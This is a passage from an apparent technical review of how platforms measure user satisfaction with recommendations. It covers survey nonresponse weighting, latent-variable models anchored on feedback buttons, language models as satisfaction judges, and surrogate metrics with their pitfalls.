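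| Method | Average error, traits known | Typical error, traits known | Average error, traits distorted | Typical error, traits distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Outcome regression | 0.1 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Doubly robust | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| Adversarial balancing | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Weighting removed only about a fifth of the error, even though the answers were missing at random and the platform knew the right traits. Outcome regression was almost perfect on average, but in half of the tests it missed by more than 6 points, which is nearly as bad as making no correction. A company decides on a launch from one test, so the error in a typical test matters more to it than the average across tests.

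It is easier to estimate the effect only on people who used the new version and answered the survey. Weighting then had an average error of 0.8 points when the traits were known. When the traits were distorted, the typical error was still only 3.1 points, but a few very large weights raised the average error to 33 points. This estimate also excludes users who didn't answer, so it can't show whether a group as a whole is better off.

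### Predicting answers nobody gave

To rank videos, a platform needs an estimate of satisfaction for every pair of user and video, including the vast majority it never asked about. It usually trains a model on the answers it has to predict the rest. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to estimate the chance of getting an answer, then trained a second to predict satisfaction, weighting each answer by the inverse of that chance and capping the weights. The predictions then helped train the recommender. In a seven-day test on Kuaishou, both watch time and the ratio of positive to negative feedback rose.

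TikTok used a similar design in 2024 to find videos that people would dislike or consider inappropriate. Its "survey-submit" model predicts whether a user will answer, relying heavily on how often they have answered before. Yu and colleagues compared a survey model trained with weights based on these predictions with one trained without them. In the table, ranking accuracy is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen video that drew the complaint than to one that did not, so random guessing would score 0.5. Calibration error is how far the average prediction is above or below the actual rate of complaints.

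| Complaint | Accuracy, unweighted | Accuracy, weighted | Calibration error, unweighted | Calibration error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't like it" | 0.742 | 0.766 | +6.2% | −5.0% |
| Sexual content | 0.753 | 0.781 | +14.7% | +2.3% |
| Inappropriate | 0.785 | 0.796 | +8.1% | −3.1% |

Weighting helped on every measure here, though for dislikes it mostly turned an overestimate into an underestimate of similar size. The gains were larger among the quarter of users with the lowest predicted chance of answering. For dislikes, accuracy in that quarter rose from 0.71 to 0.855. Calibration there remained poor for some complaints. Predictions of complaints about sexual content were 74% too low before weighting and 46% too low after.

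All these figures come from people who answered, because predictions can't be checked for people who didn't. Even the least willing quarter eventually responded. They may be the best available stand-ins for silent users, but the test can't show that the two groups feel the same.

Yu and colleagues also make a mistake in how they define overall satisfaction. They write the chance that a user likes a video, given that the survey appeared, as

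P(like | shown) = P(like | answered) × P(answered | shown)

If 80% of people who answer like the video and 5% of people answer, this gives 4%. That is the correct chance that someone likes the video and says so. As a measure of satisfaction, it counts all the silent users as not liking the video. The full formula has another term,

P(like | silent) × P(silent | shown)

and nobody knows its first factor. Fortunately, the metric that TikTok used to evaluate its tests doesn't depend on the faulty equation. It divides the weighted number of complaints by the weighted number of answers, which is a standard weighted average and treats silent users as resembling respondents with similar traits.

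In a live test, the share of answers complaining about sexual content fell by 1.44% without weighting and by 3.9% with it. Yu and colleagues take the larger drop as confirmation that the method works, but weighting can increase an estimate without making it more accurate.

#### Meta's interest model

In January 2026, Meta described a small model for Facebook Reels that predicts how people would answer a survey question. The question, about matching interests, is the one Bakhshi and colleagues used for comparison. Meta shows it in randomly chosen viewing sessions and weights the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse. The model then learns to predict favorable answers, mostly from the main ranking system's existing predictions of likes, shares and other behavior.

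Meta compared it with the rule of thumb it had used before. Precision, the share of videos flagged as interesting that really were, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of interesting videos that got flagged, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Together these percentages imply that about 39% of the videos matched people's interests, which makes it possible to work out what happened to a typical 1,000:

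| Out of 1,000 rated videos | Old rule | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting and flagged | 178 | 260 |
| Flagged but not interesting | 191 | 151 |
| Interesting but missed | 215 | 133 |

Meta's old rule was slightly less accurate than assuming that no video interested anyone, which would have been right 61% of the time. The new model is clearly better, but it still misses a third of the videos that people say match their interests, and more than a third of the videos it flags don't match them.

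Meta then tested the model in its ranking system on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of content rules fell by 0.34%. The change in ratings is large for a test of this kind and probably reflects a real improvement. Its size is uncertain, though, because the new ranking may also have changed who answered the survey, as happened in the simulation by Yildiz and colleagues, and Meta didn't publish response rates for the two versions.

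#### Kuaishou's newer system

Kuaishou's 2026 system trains the ranking model on new survey answers as they arrive, instead of first building a separate satisfaction model. In offline tests, it ranked videos 3.2% better on average than a version of Zhang and colleagues' method, but these tests used only videos that people had answered survey questions about.

The researchers also ran seven-day live tests in two parts of the app. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both. The survey's trigger makes the satisfaction results harder to interpret. If the new ranking changed which videos people skipped in the first few seconds, it also changed which videos people were surveyed about, so the answers before and after may be about different kinds of viewing.

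### Results by group

The published results for these systems don't include the figures needed to estimate a utility gap between, say, older and younger users. Kuaishou reports its 2026 results separately for two parts of the app but not for different kinds of users. TikTok divides users by their predicted willingness to answer. Meta gives only overall results for its interest model and lists better personalization for "diverse user cohorts" as future work. Bakhshi and colleagues report separate predictions for people with little history on the platform. LinkedIn comes closest because it reports corrected scores for individual countries, although it did so to compare two versions of an app.

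Google's 2020 study (Christakopoulou et al.) put users into random buckets, then sorted the buckets by response rate to compare its live results. Unsatisfying engagement fell most in buckets where few people responded and rose slightly in those with the highest response rates. Because users were assigned at random, some of the differences between buckets may have been luck, and a bucket with a low response rate isn't necessarily full of people who dislike surveys.

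Response rates can differ a lot between the groups being compared. Park and colleagues found that only 1% to 3% of Samsung's chat customers in countries such as India, Canada and the United Kingdom gave a rating, far below the rate in the United States, while average scores were similar. These scores don't show that customers were equally satisfied everywhere, because they come from very different fractions of each country's customers. Those who gave no rating may have been much less happy in one country than in another.

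Large platforms can collect enough answers to compare groups, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the lack of group results. If about 60% of users are satisfied, estimating the gap between two groups to within 5 percentage points takes around 740 answers from each. At Kuaishou's rate of answers per view, collecting them requires somewhat more than 7 million views per group. Estimating the gap to within 1 point takes about 18,400 answers and more than 180 million views per group, which is still feasible for a large group on a large app. It is much harder for a small minority or a small job board, and weighting increases the number of answers required.

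An evaluator also has to know which group each person belongs to. Higley and colleagues ask about demographics and other personal characteristics in every fifth weekly survey, partly so that researchers can check whether a recommender is fair. This works for people who fill in the surveys, but to weight their answers properly, the evaluator also needs to know how many people in each group were asked and didn't respond. That information has to come from outside the survey, such as from a question at sign-up.

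## Inferring the outcome from behavior

Fewer than one in 10,000 video views on Kuaishou produces a survey answer, but the log records some behavior for every view. A *latent variable model*, a statistical model that infers an unrecorded variable from recorded ones, could in principle use this behavior to estimate what users who didn't answer thought. It would need outside information, because two people can close the same job posting after ten seconds for very different reasons.

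Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, get that information from a single button. Their model covers Twitter notifications that an algorithm picked, such as "User A just tweeted after a long time". Each one had a "See less often" button in the notifications tab, and they assume that users never press it on a notification they value. Pressing the button is an example of an *anchor*, a recorded signal whose relation to the hidden variable is assumed to be known.

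The hidden variable V is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if not. It represents the recommendation's overall value, so it is closer to utility than to sentiment (S). The goal is to estimate the probability that V is 1 given everything the user did. A platform could rank by this probability instead of by a weighted sum with hand-picked serving weights. The probability can also reflect combinations of behaviors that mean something different together than separately, which a weighted sum can't.

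### Three assumptions about the button

The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the chance of the second. Variables with arrows into the button are its parents, and variables it points to are its children. V has an arrow to every behavior except seeing the notification in the tab, because people open that tab for many other reasons.

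The first assumption is that, whatever else a user did, their chance of pressing the button depends on whether they valued the notification. A button that people pressed only by accident would violate this assumption.

The button must also have no children, so pressing it doesn't affect any other behavior in the model. This is plausible for strong feedback, because it is usually the last thing a person does with an item. This assumption also makes the calculation much smaller. The model's 14 other behaviors could form up to 16,384 combinations, but the chance of a press depends only on V and the button's three other parents: whether the user saw the notification in the tab, clicked it there, or opened it from the phone's home screen.

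Finally, a press must be equally strong evidence of dislike whatever the user did before it. Suppose people who press without opening a notification always dislike it, while a tenth of those who press after opening it enjoyed the tweet but have had enough of the topic. A press after opening would be weaker evidence of dislike, and the assumption would fail. Milli and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people give such strong feedback only when they are sure.

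### Solving for the hidden share

Take all the notifications that drew one particular pattern of behavior, b, such as opening the tweet and watching its video. Write p₁ for the chance that a user presses the button on a valued notification with this pattern, and p₀ for the chance on an unvalued one. Then

P(pressed, b) = p₁ · P(valued, b) + p₀ · P(unvalued, b)

P(not pressed, b) = (1 − p₁) · P(valued, b) + (1 − p₀) · P(unvalued, b)

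The left-hand sides come from the log. If p₁ and p₀ are known, the two equations have two unknowns, P(valued, b) and P(unvalued, b). The coefficient matrix has determinant p₁ − p₀, which is nonzero by the first assumption, so the equations have exactly one solution. Solving them for every pattern gives the probability of value for every combination of behaviors, which completes the proof.

For the share of notifications with pattern b that users valued, the solution is

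share valued = (p₀ − press rate) / (p₀ − p₁)

Suppose users press the button on 2% of the items they don't value and 0.1% of the items they do. If they press it on 0.575% of the items with pattern b, then they value (2 − 0.575)/(2 − 0.1), or 75%, of those items. As a check, out of 100,000 such items, the 75,000 valued ones get 75 presses and the 25,000 unvalued ones get 500, for a total of 575, or 0.575%.

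Because presses are rare, the method needs a lot of data. Dividing by a difference of 1.9 percentage points makes any error in the press rate about 53 times larger. The estimate of 75% has a margin of error of about 8 points with 10,000 items that share this pattern, and about 25 points with 1,000. Collecting enough data is manageable on Twitter, where Milli and colleagues had data on millions of users, but not on a small job board.

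### Where the press rates come from

The chances p₁ and p₀ depend on V, so the log doesn't contain them. Milli and colleagues derive them from four other quantities.

| Quantity | Source | Value for Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| How often each combination of behaviors occurs | Log | Three days of notifications |
| Share of all notifications that users value | Assumption | 50% |
| Share of presses that fall on valued notifications | Assumption | 0 |
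| How often valued and unvalued notifications lead to each combination of the button's other parents | Comparison of random and algorithmic notifications | Estimated |

If V were the button's only parent, the first three would be enough. Suppose users press the button on 1,050 of 100,000 items, half of the items are valued, and 50 of the presses fall on valued items. Users then press the button on 0.1% of valued items (50 of 50,000) and 2% of unvalued items (1,000 of 50,000).

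Clicking and opening also affect the button, so the Twitter model needs the fourth quantity as well. To estimate it, Milli and colleagues compare notifications Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They assume that users value none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones, and that users respond to a valued notification the same way whichever method picked it.

Suppose users click 7% of random notifications and 10% of chosen ones, and that they value none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. The click rate for unvalued notifications is then 7%, so the valued half of the chosen notifications must have a click rate of 13% to bring the average to 10%. Valued notifications therefore account for 65% of the clicks on chosen notifications. The Twitter model's estimate of this share is also 65%, which suggests that random notifications got about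 70% as many clicks as chosen ones.

Users very likely valued some of the random notifications. If they valued 20%, the same click rates would imply that 75% of clicks were on valued notifications.

A more serious objection is that past optimization biases the comparison. Suppose the algorithm learns to pick clickbait, and the click rate on its notifications doubles to 20% while the rate on random ones stays at 7%. The same calculation then puts the share of clicks that are on valued notifications at 82.5%. Clicks seem more valuable because the platform has become better at attracting them. Milli and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the method a heuristic for rough estimates. They suggest refitting the model regularly as people's habits change, but refitting would make this error worse. A better remedy would be to ask a sample of people who received random notifications whether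 they valued them, and to use their answers to estimate how behavior relates to value.

### A group that complains less

Suppose one group of users presses the button half as often as others, perhaps because its members don't expect feedback to change anything. They value 75% of the items with pattern b, just as others do, but press the button on 0.2875% of them. An evaluator who applies the general rates of 2% and 0.1% would estimate that the group values (2 − 0.2875)/1.9, or 90%, of these items. The group that complains less therefore appears 15 percentage points better served, although the two groups are equally satisfied.

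The general rates will be close to these figures if the quiet group is small. If it makes up half of all users, pooling the data gives rates of 1.5% and 0.075%. With those rates, the valued share appears to be 85% in the quiet group and 65% in the other. Both estimates are wrong, and the 20-point gap between them is false.

The group's own rates of 1% and 0.05% would give the correct answer of 75%. Fitting the model separately for each group, the obvious solution, would hide any overall gap between the groups because of the assumption that users value half of all notifications. The average inferred probability has to equal that assumed share in any data used to fit the model, so both groups would average 50%, however badly the platform served one of them. For the same reason, refitting the model each year can't show whether notifications have improved.

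The assumed share of valued items matters less for ranking, which is what Milli and colleagues designed the model to do. They argue that changing the share only rescales the results, so it hardly affects which notifications rank highest. But an evaluator estimating a utility gap between groups needs the actual level of utility. The evaluator would have to ask a random sample from each group how many items they valued, and use each group's share in its model.

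### What the Twitter model learned

Milli and colleagues tried three versions of the network. The first treats all behaviors as unrelated once value is known. The second adds links where one behavior requires another, as replying to a tweet requires opening it. The third also lets clicking and opening affect the button. The table shows the probability that a user valued a notification, given one behavior. Some figures fall outside the range from 0 to 1, a sign that the assumptions behind them are wrong.

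| Behavior | Unrelated behaviors | Required links only | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned off notifications | −99.74 | −0.93 | −0.07 |
| Clicked in the notifications tab | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opened from the home screen | −0.37 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watched the video | −0.48 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Followed a link | −0.30 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favorited | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
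| Retweeted | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Stayed more than 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Quoted the tweet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If half of all notifications are unvalued and receive all the button presses, their press rate is twice the average, and no behavior should be associated with a higher rate. An estimate is negative when the press rate for a behavior exceeds that limit. The figure of −1.19 implies that people who clicked pressed the button about 4.4 times as often as average.

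The second version gives possible values for every behavior except turning off notifications, but most of them are below 0.5, which would mean that watching a video or following a link suggests the user did not value the notification. Milli and colleagues traced this to people who click to find out what a notification is about before deciding they want fewer like it. Once they added arrows from clicking and opening to the button, every behavior except turning off notifications raised the probability of value above 0.5. They expect the same in other recommenders, since people often have to engage with an item before they can judge it.

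The final model also distinguishes situations that a weighted sum would treat alike. It assigns a probability of 0.91 when someone spends a long time in the app after opening a notification from the home screen, but only 0.64 when they do so after a click in the notifications tab. The lower probability makes sense because people who click in the tab were already using Twitter and may have stayed for other reasons.

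Some of the other figures are harder to accept. The probability for staying more than 20 seconds goes from 0.02 to 0.99 depending on which arrows the network contains, and the higher value is above the figure for retweeting. The value of 1.00 for quoting means that almost nobody who quoted a tweet had also pressed the button. That doesn't establish that they all valued the tweet, since people sometimes quote a tweet to mock it. Milli and colleagues mention users who reply out of anger, yet the model puts replies at 0.93. An angry user who has already replied may feel no need to press the button as well, and the model treats the missing press as approval.

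### Judging the model without engagement

Milli and colleagues deliberately don't report their model's effect on clicks or time spent. They argue that if value differs from engagement, engagement can't be used to judge a measure of value. Instead, they check whether the model's results match their expectations that ordinary behaviors raise the probability of value and that favoriting a tweet is stronger evidence of value than clicking on it.

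The final model passes, but the test is fairly easy. The researchers changed the network after an earlier version failed, so the final version's success partly reflects their own expectations. The result about time spent after opening a notification is more convincing, because they did not have to adjust the network to get it.

They also discuss other types of validity and propose checks that they did not carry out, such as whether inferred value predicts survey answers, whether it differs by the race or sex of a tweet's author, and whether complaints rise after the platform starts ranking by it. The later Twitter audit did ask people what they wanted to see, but it tested the platform's existing algorithm.

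User interviews matter when choosing an anchor. People used the favorite button to bookmark tweets or end a conversation politely, as well as to show that they valued a tweet. "See less often" could also be ambiguous, because someone might value notifications about a friend's tweets and still want fewer of them.

This ambiguity can change the results considerably. In the example with 1,050 presses on 100,000 items, about 5% of presses fell on valued items, and the valued share for pattern b was 75%. If the evaluator had assumed that no presses fell on valued items, as Milli and colleagues do, the estimate would have been 73%. If a fifth of presses fell on valued items, the true share would be 88%. The order of the patterns would be the same in all three cases, so an imperfect anchor can still be good enough for ranking.

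A platform can measure this quantity by asking people who have just pressed the button whether they valued the item. If the true figure is near 5%, 400 answers would estimate it to within about 2 percentage points, apart from nonresponse bias. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) uses a cruder method, counting a Facebook "love" reaction as one unit of value and judging other behaviors by their correlation with it, but also notes that a platform could measure value with surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, by Kuaishou researchers, gives as one reason for surveys that the absolute level of satisfaction is difficult to define from behavior, even with many signals.

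Other methods also rely on outside assumptions. Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do. This requires less than knowing exactly what a button means, but it helps only where people rate things.

### Beyond yes and no

A yes-or-no variable can't represent how much a recommendation is worth. Two groups might each value 75% of their job recommendations, even though one group gets interviews from them and the other only finds them mildly interesting to read. The model would give both groups the same score, and the evaluator would miss a large utility gap.

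*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for YouTube Shorts that replaces the single yes or no with three hidden numbers, which represent how much a person consumes, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. Suppose three people watch the same long video to the end, then one scrolls on, one presses like and one presses dislike. Their consumption is identical, so a model that used only watch time couldn't distinguish them.

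The model also separates the signals from things that distort them. A baseline predicts each behavior from the length of the video, the circumstances of the session and how readily the person usually responds. The hidden numbers then account for what the baseline leaves unexplained. Chang and colleagues let each number influence only certain behaviors so that its meaning stays stable. Likes, dislikes and survey answers anchor the positive-negative scale by determining which end is positive, and this doesn't require specifying an exact probability.

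In three separately trained versions, videos people liked and videos that drew negative feedback were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart on this scale. The similar gap across versions is good evidence that the scale is stable. It is much weaker evidence that the scale measures enjoyment in people who gave no feedback, because the training data included both kinds of feedback.

The new model predicted likes and dislikes better than the previous system did, but it was slightly worse at predicting whether people finished a video. Chang and colleagues attribute this decline to the old system's reliance on short videos, which people finish more often. In a 14-day test, YouTube's main "viewer enjoyment" metric rose by 2.67%. That is a large gain for a mature platform, but the paper doesn't define the metric, so it is hard to tell how much the metric depends on the same signals that trained the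 model.

The baseline could help with the group that complains less, because the model can learn that some people rarely press anything and stop treating their silence as approval. But it could also hide a real problem. People may rarely press like because they keep getting bad recommendations, and the baseline would then attribute their lack of enthusiasm to personality. An evaluator who compared the groups' hidden scores would then underestimate the real gap.

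### Language models as judges of satisfaction

Language models offer a different way to interpret ambiguous behavior because they can take into account what the user was looking at. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the AI-written summaries above search results. Someone who spends a minute reading a page below the summary may be looking for something the summary left out, or the summary may have made them curious about a related topic. Comparing the query, the summary and the page can help to tell which.

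Their system labels each behavior as a positive, negative or neutral sign, then predicts a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers, from Renmin University and Baidu, compared these predictions with users' own ratings from two sources. A commercial search engine had logged ratings for 6,589 queries through a pop-up, and 31 people had rated 554 queries in a laboratory study. For the search logs, the researchers trained the language model on 80% of the queries and tested it on the rest. For the laboratory data, they used a model without special training.

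| Method | Correlation with ratings, search logs | Correlation with ratings, laboratory study |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with text and behavior | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Decision trees with behavior and a quality score | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Language model with text only (G-Eval-Sat) | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Even with this improvement, most of the differences between ratings remain unexplained. The system's predictions on the search logs were off by an average of 1.08 points on a scale spanning only four points. To see how much behavior contributed, Wang and colleagues removed the behavioral data from an untrained version of the system. The correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.35 on the logs and from 0.41 to 0.29 in the laboratory study.

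Text can also improve predictions based on behavior. In *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (2025), the baseline used 235 behavioral features to predict satisfaction with a search. Adding a language model's judgments of how useful each document was improved the predictions more than adding human judgments of relevance did.

#### Complaints that people don't write down

One way to infer whether a chatbot's response dissatisfied a user is to look at the user's next message. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested this on 824 messages from 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. They scored each method by the share of the messages it flagged that did follow a dissatisfying response, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. About 17.8% of all the messages followed such a response, so guessing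 would score about the same.

A small language model trained on the users' messages scored 33%, and GPT-5.1 without training scored 26%. The small model scored 32% when given only the chatbot's response, so the user's reply added little information. Some other methods did better when they compared the reply with the user's previous message. One of these, which looks for unusual messages, improved from 20% to 33% when it had both messages. A one-word reply such as "SHORTER" is easier to interpret after a long and polite request.

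In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected more direct evidence of what people leave unsaid. They asked 1,058 people to talk to chatbots about tasks they chose themselves and to note privately why they sent each message and how they felt about each response. In one conversation, a nervous first-time traveler asked how to prepare for a trip. The traveler found the answer generic and was annoyed that it ignored the conference they were attending, but in their next message they only asked for a more structured breakdown.

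Three leading models of early 2026 tried to infer these thoughts from the conversation, including the user's next message if there was one. Another language model rated how well each guess matched the user's note, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.93 for users' reasons and 2.54 for their reactions, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 partial overlap. Newer models may do better, but some of the information isn't in the text, because several reactions could lead to the same message. The private notes revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, while the messages revealed only 450.

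These notes are also an imperfect standard because, as Jin and colleagues point out, people who know they must record their thoughts may form sharper opinions than they otherwise would. Even so, an evaluator who relied on complaints in the conversation would miss much of the dissatisfaction. If one group complains openly and another politely rephrases its request, the evaluator would also misjudge the gap in satisfaction between them.

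#### Knowing the topic but not the reaction

Language models do better when they only have to describe a person's interests. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Google used one to summarize what people watch on a large video platform. They surveyed thousands of American users, showing each user three videos they had recently watched and the model's label for the topic. Over 80% said the label described the videos very or extremely closely, and 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on that topic.

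These percentages imply that at least 9% of people found the label accurate but weren't strongly interested in more. The survey included only people who remembered watching the videos, which probably left out many forgettable recommendations. The model's mistakes included counting occasional viewing as an interest and including past interests that people had lost.

Predicting whether someone will like a particular result is harder. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, interviewed 21 computer scientists while they used a research assistant that adapted its reports to their work. The participants made 1,044 judgments and were satisfied with 73% of what they saw. Four language models then predicted some of these judgments, given six examples and the same material the users had. None did significantly better than always guessing that the user was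 satisfied, which was right two thirds of the time in this test.

The researchers deliberately made the test difficult by including, for each result a user disliked, the most similar one the same user had liked. The test was also small, and Balepur and colleagues suggest that training on more data might help. The search study had an easier task, since some of its summaries were clearly better than others, and it could use both behavior and thousands of ratings for training. Still, a recommender has to tell apart similar recommendations for the same person when it ranks a shortlist.

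Comparisons between groups remain unreliable even after averaging over many users removes some of the error in individual predictions. A correlation of 0.46 means that predictions account for about a fifth of the variation in ratings, so a well-calibrated model's predictions stay close to the overall average. If one group's true satisfaction is 0.5 points lower than another's, and dissatisfaction affects behavior in the same way in both, the predicted gap would be only about 0.1 points, even with millions of users. An evaluator needs actual ratings from a random sample of each group to find out how much the predictions understate the gap.

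## Testing proxies against outcomes that arrive late or rarely

A platform that can't wait for an outcome, or can collect it from only a few people, has to judge a new ranker by a *proxy*, a recorded quantity used in its place. Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for decades. A cancer trial may need years to show whether a drug prolongs life, but a scan can show within months whether tumors have shrunk. Researchers call an early measure a *surrogate* when they use it to estimate a treatment's effect on a later outcome.

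### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set a strict standard. An early measure qualifies as a surrogate only if testing whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid way to test whether it affects the true outcome. The main condition is that the measure captures everything the treatment does to the outcome. Write M for the early measure, L for the later outcome and Z for whether a person got the treatment. Then

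P(L | M, Z) = P(L | M)

A proxy must predict the outcome and account for the treatment's full effect on it. If tumor shrinkage is the proxy for survival, for example, then among patients whose tumors shrank by the same amount, those who took the drug must live as long as those who took a placebo.

Few measures can meet this standard, because most drugs do more than one thing. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "very high, and probably unrealistic". *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for people planning trials, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

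### The surrogate index

A single early measure will rarely capture everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several.

1. Take older data that contain both the early measures and the later outcome, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from the measures. The prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Run a new experiment, record only the early measures, and calculate the index for each person.
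3. Subtract the average index in the control group from the average in the treatment group.

In a test on a California job training program, employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting for the full nine years of data.

The method assumes that the experiment assigned people at random and that the treatment affects the later outcome only through the early measures, which is Prentice's condition applied to several measures at once. It also assumes *comparability*, meaning that the early measures predict the outcome in the same way in the old data and the new experiment. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) explains what these last two assumptions mean for a company testing price discounts. A discount must affect long-term retention and revenue only through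 what the company records early on, such as how much content customers consume. Customers in the experiment must also be as likely to stay as past customers with the same early record.

If nobody in the experiment has a later outcome yet, the data can't show whether the treatment affects that outcome other than through the surrogates, and *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* adds that such effects are common. The index's standard errors are smaller because it leaves out variation that the early measures can't explain, and they don't account for the possibility that an assumption is wrong.

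Comparability can fail because people act on the proxy. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. One participant described a team that finds a link between engagement on day 7 and engagement on day 60, then raises day-7 engagement by sending a notification every seven days. The link then no longer applies, because the notification changes who is active on day 7 without changing why people stay.

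An index can also mislead when a redesign works entirely through the recorded measure. Suppose half of an app's users are keen and half are lukewarm. Without clicking, keen users have a 60% chance of returning next month and lukewarm users a 20% chance. Clicking raises either chance by 10 percentage points. Under the old design, all the keen users click and none of the lukewarm users do, so 70% of clickers and 20% of non-clickers return, or 45% of users overall. A new design gets everyone to click. The index applies the old clickers' return rate to everyone and predicts that 70% will return. The true rate is 50%, so the predicted gain of 25 points is five times the actual gain.

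The error comes from users' keenness, which affects both clicking and returning but isn't in the data. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develop versions of the method for such hidden traits.

### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate can be misleading about even the direction of an effect. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, which are disturbances of the heart's rhythm associated with a higher risk of cardiac death. The drug was approved because it reduced arrhythmias, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. This is an example of the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and better surrogate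 values are associated with better outcomes.

Suppose a news app tests a redesign that raises clicks by 0.10 per visit. In older data, each extra click is associated with 0.5 points more satisfaction, so the proxy predicts a gain of 0.05 points. But the redesign gets some of its clicks through misleading headlines, which directly lower satisfaction by 0.08 points.

true effect = 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.08 = −0.03

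Testing the redesign on more users would only reduce the uncertainty around the predicted gain of 0.05. The harm from misleading headlines can also differ between groups. If they reduce the effect by 0.08 for one group and 0.02 for another, the true effects are −0.03 and +0.03, but the proxy shows the same gain for both.

The paradox can arise without any such side effect. Suppose the redesign raises clicks by 0.20 among three quarters of users, who gain no satisfaction from clicking, and lowers clicks by 0.20 among the rest, who gain 1 unit of satisfaction from each click. Average clicks rise by 0.10 and average satisfaction falls by 0.05.

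Most participants in the workshop thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, and that published accounts exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. Microsoft once looked for an experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later significant in the other, and couldn't find one. But participants named three areas where reversals are more common: content quality, pricing, and aggressive efforts to make money from games.

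Two of the cases that Sigerson and colleagues cite concern content quality. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually came back less often. When Facebook sent people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. Many evaluators of recommenders need to judge changes to content quality, so the general rarity of reversals is less reassuring for them. Companies also tend to stop tests that start badly, which leaves few chances to see a bad start turn into a good result.

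### Comparing experiments instead of users

Platforms often defend a proxy with the weak evidence that people who score higher on it are more likely to stay. Someone with a lot of free time will use an app more this week and is also more likely to be using it in six months, whatever it recommends. Researchers compared a range of methods based on ordinary usage data with a 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora. The methods often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, and sometimes got the sign wrong.

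In cancer research, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that a marker can predict which patients will survive even when a treatment's effect on the marker doesn't predict its effect on survival. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives an online equivalent, in which people who click more may also buy more, but a change that makes content more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases.

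Past experiments provide better evidence. Each one yields estimates of its effects on the proxy and on the outcome, and an evaluator can plot the pair as a point. If the points from a hundred experiments lie along a rising line, changes that raised the proxy have generally raised the outcome too. Side effects such as the misleading headlines are evidence against the proxy, because the measured outcome includes them.

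*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) argues that using averages from whole experiments relaxes the assumptions behind the surrogate index, but notes that a platform then needs at least as many past experiments as early measures, and usually far more.

#### Noise that looks like agreement

Analysts usually estimate a treatment's effects on the proxy and on the outcome from the same users, which makes the proxy look better than it is. If the treatment group happens to include more enthusiasts, both clicks and retention will be higher there, even if the treatment did nothing. Analysts can show this with placebo experiments, in which they randomly reassign the treatment labels in real data and plot the estimated effects on the proxy against those on the outcome. The points still suggest strong relationships, even though there are no real effects.

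For any proxy and outcome,

observed covariance = covariance of the true effects + covariance of the errors

The error term shrinks when each experiment has more users, but not when there are more experiments. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) gives a simulated example in which the true effects on the proxy and the long-term outcome have a correlation of only 0.2. The estimation errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The estimated effects therefore have a correlation of (0.2 + 2 × 0.7)/3, or 0.53, which makes a poor proxy look better than it is. In the paper's real data from a large recommender, the errors for many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the errors for the long-term outcome.

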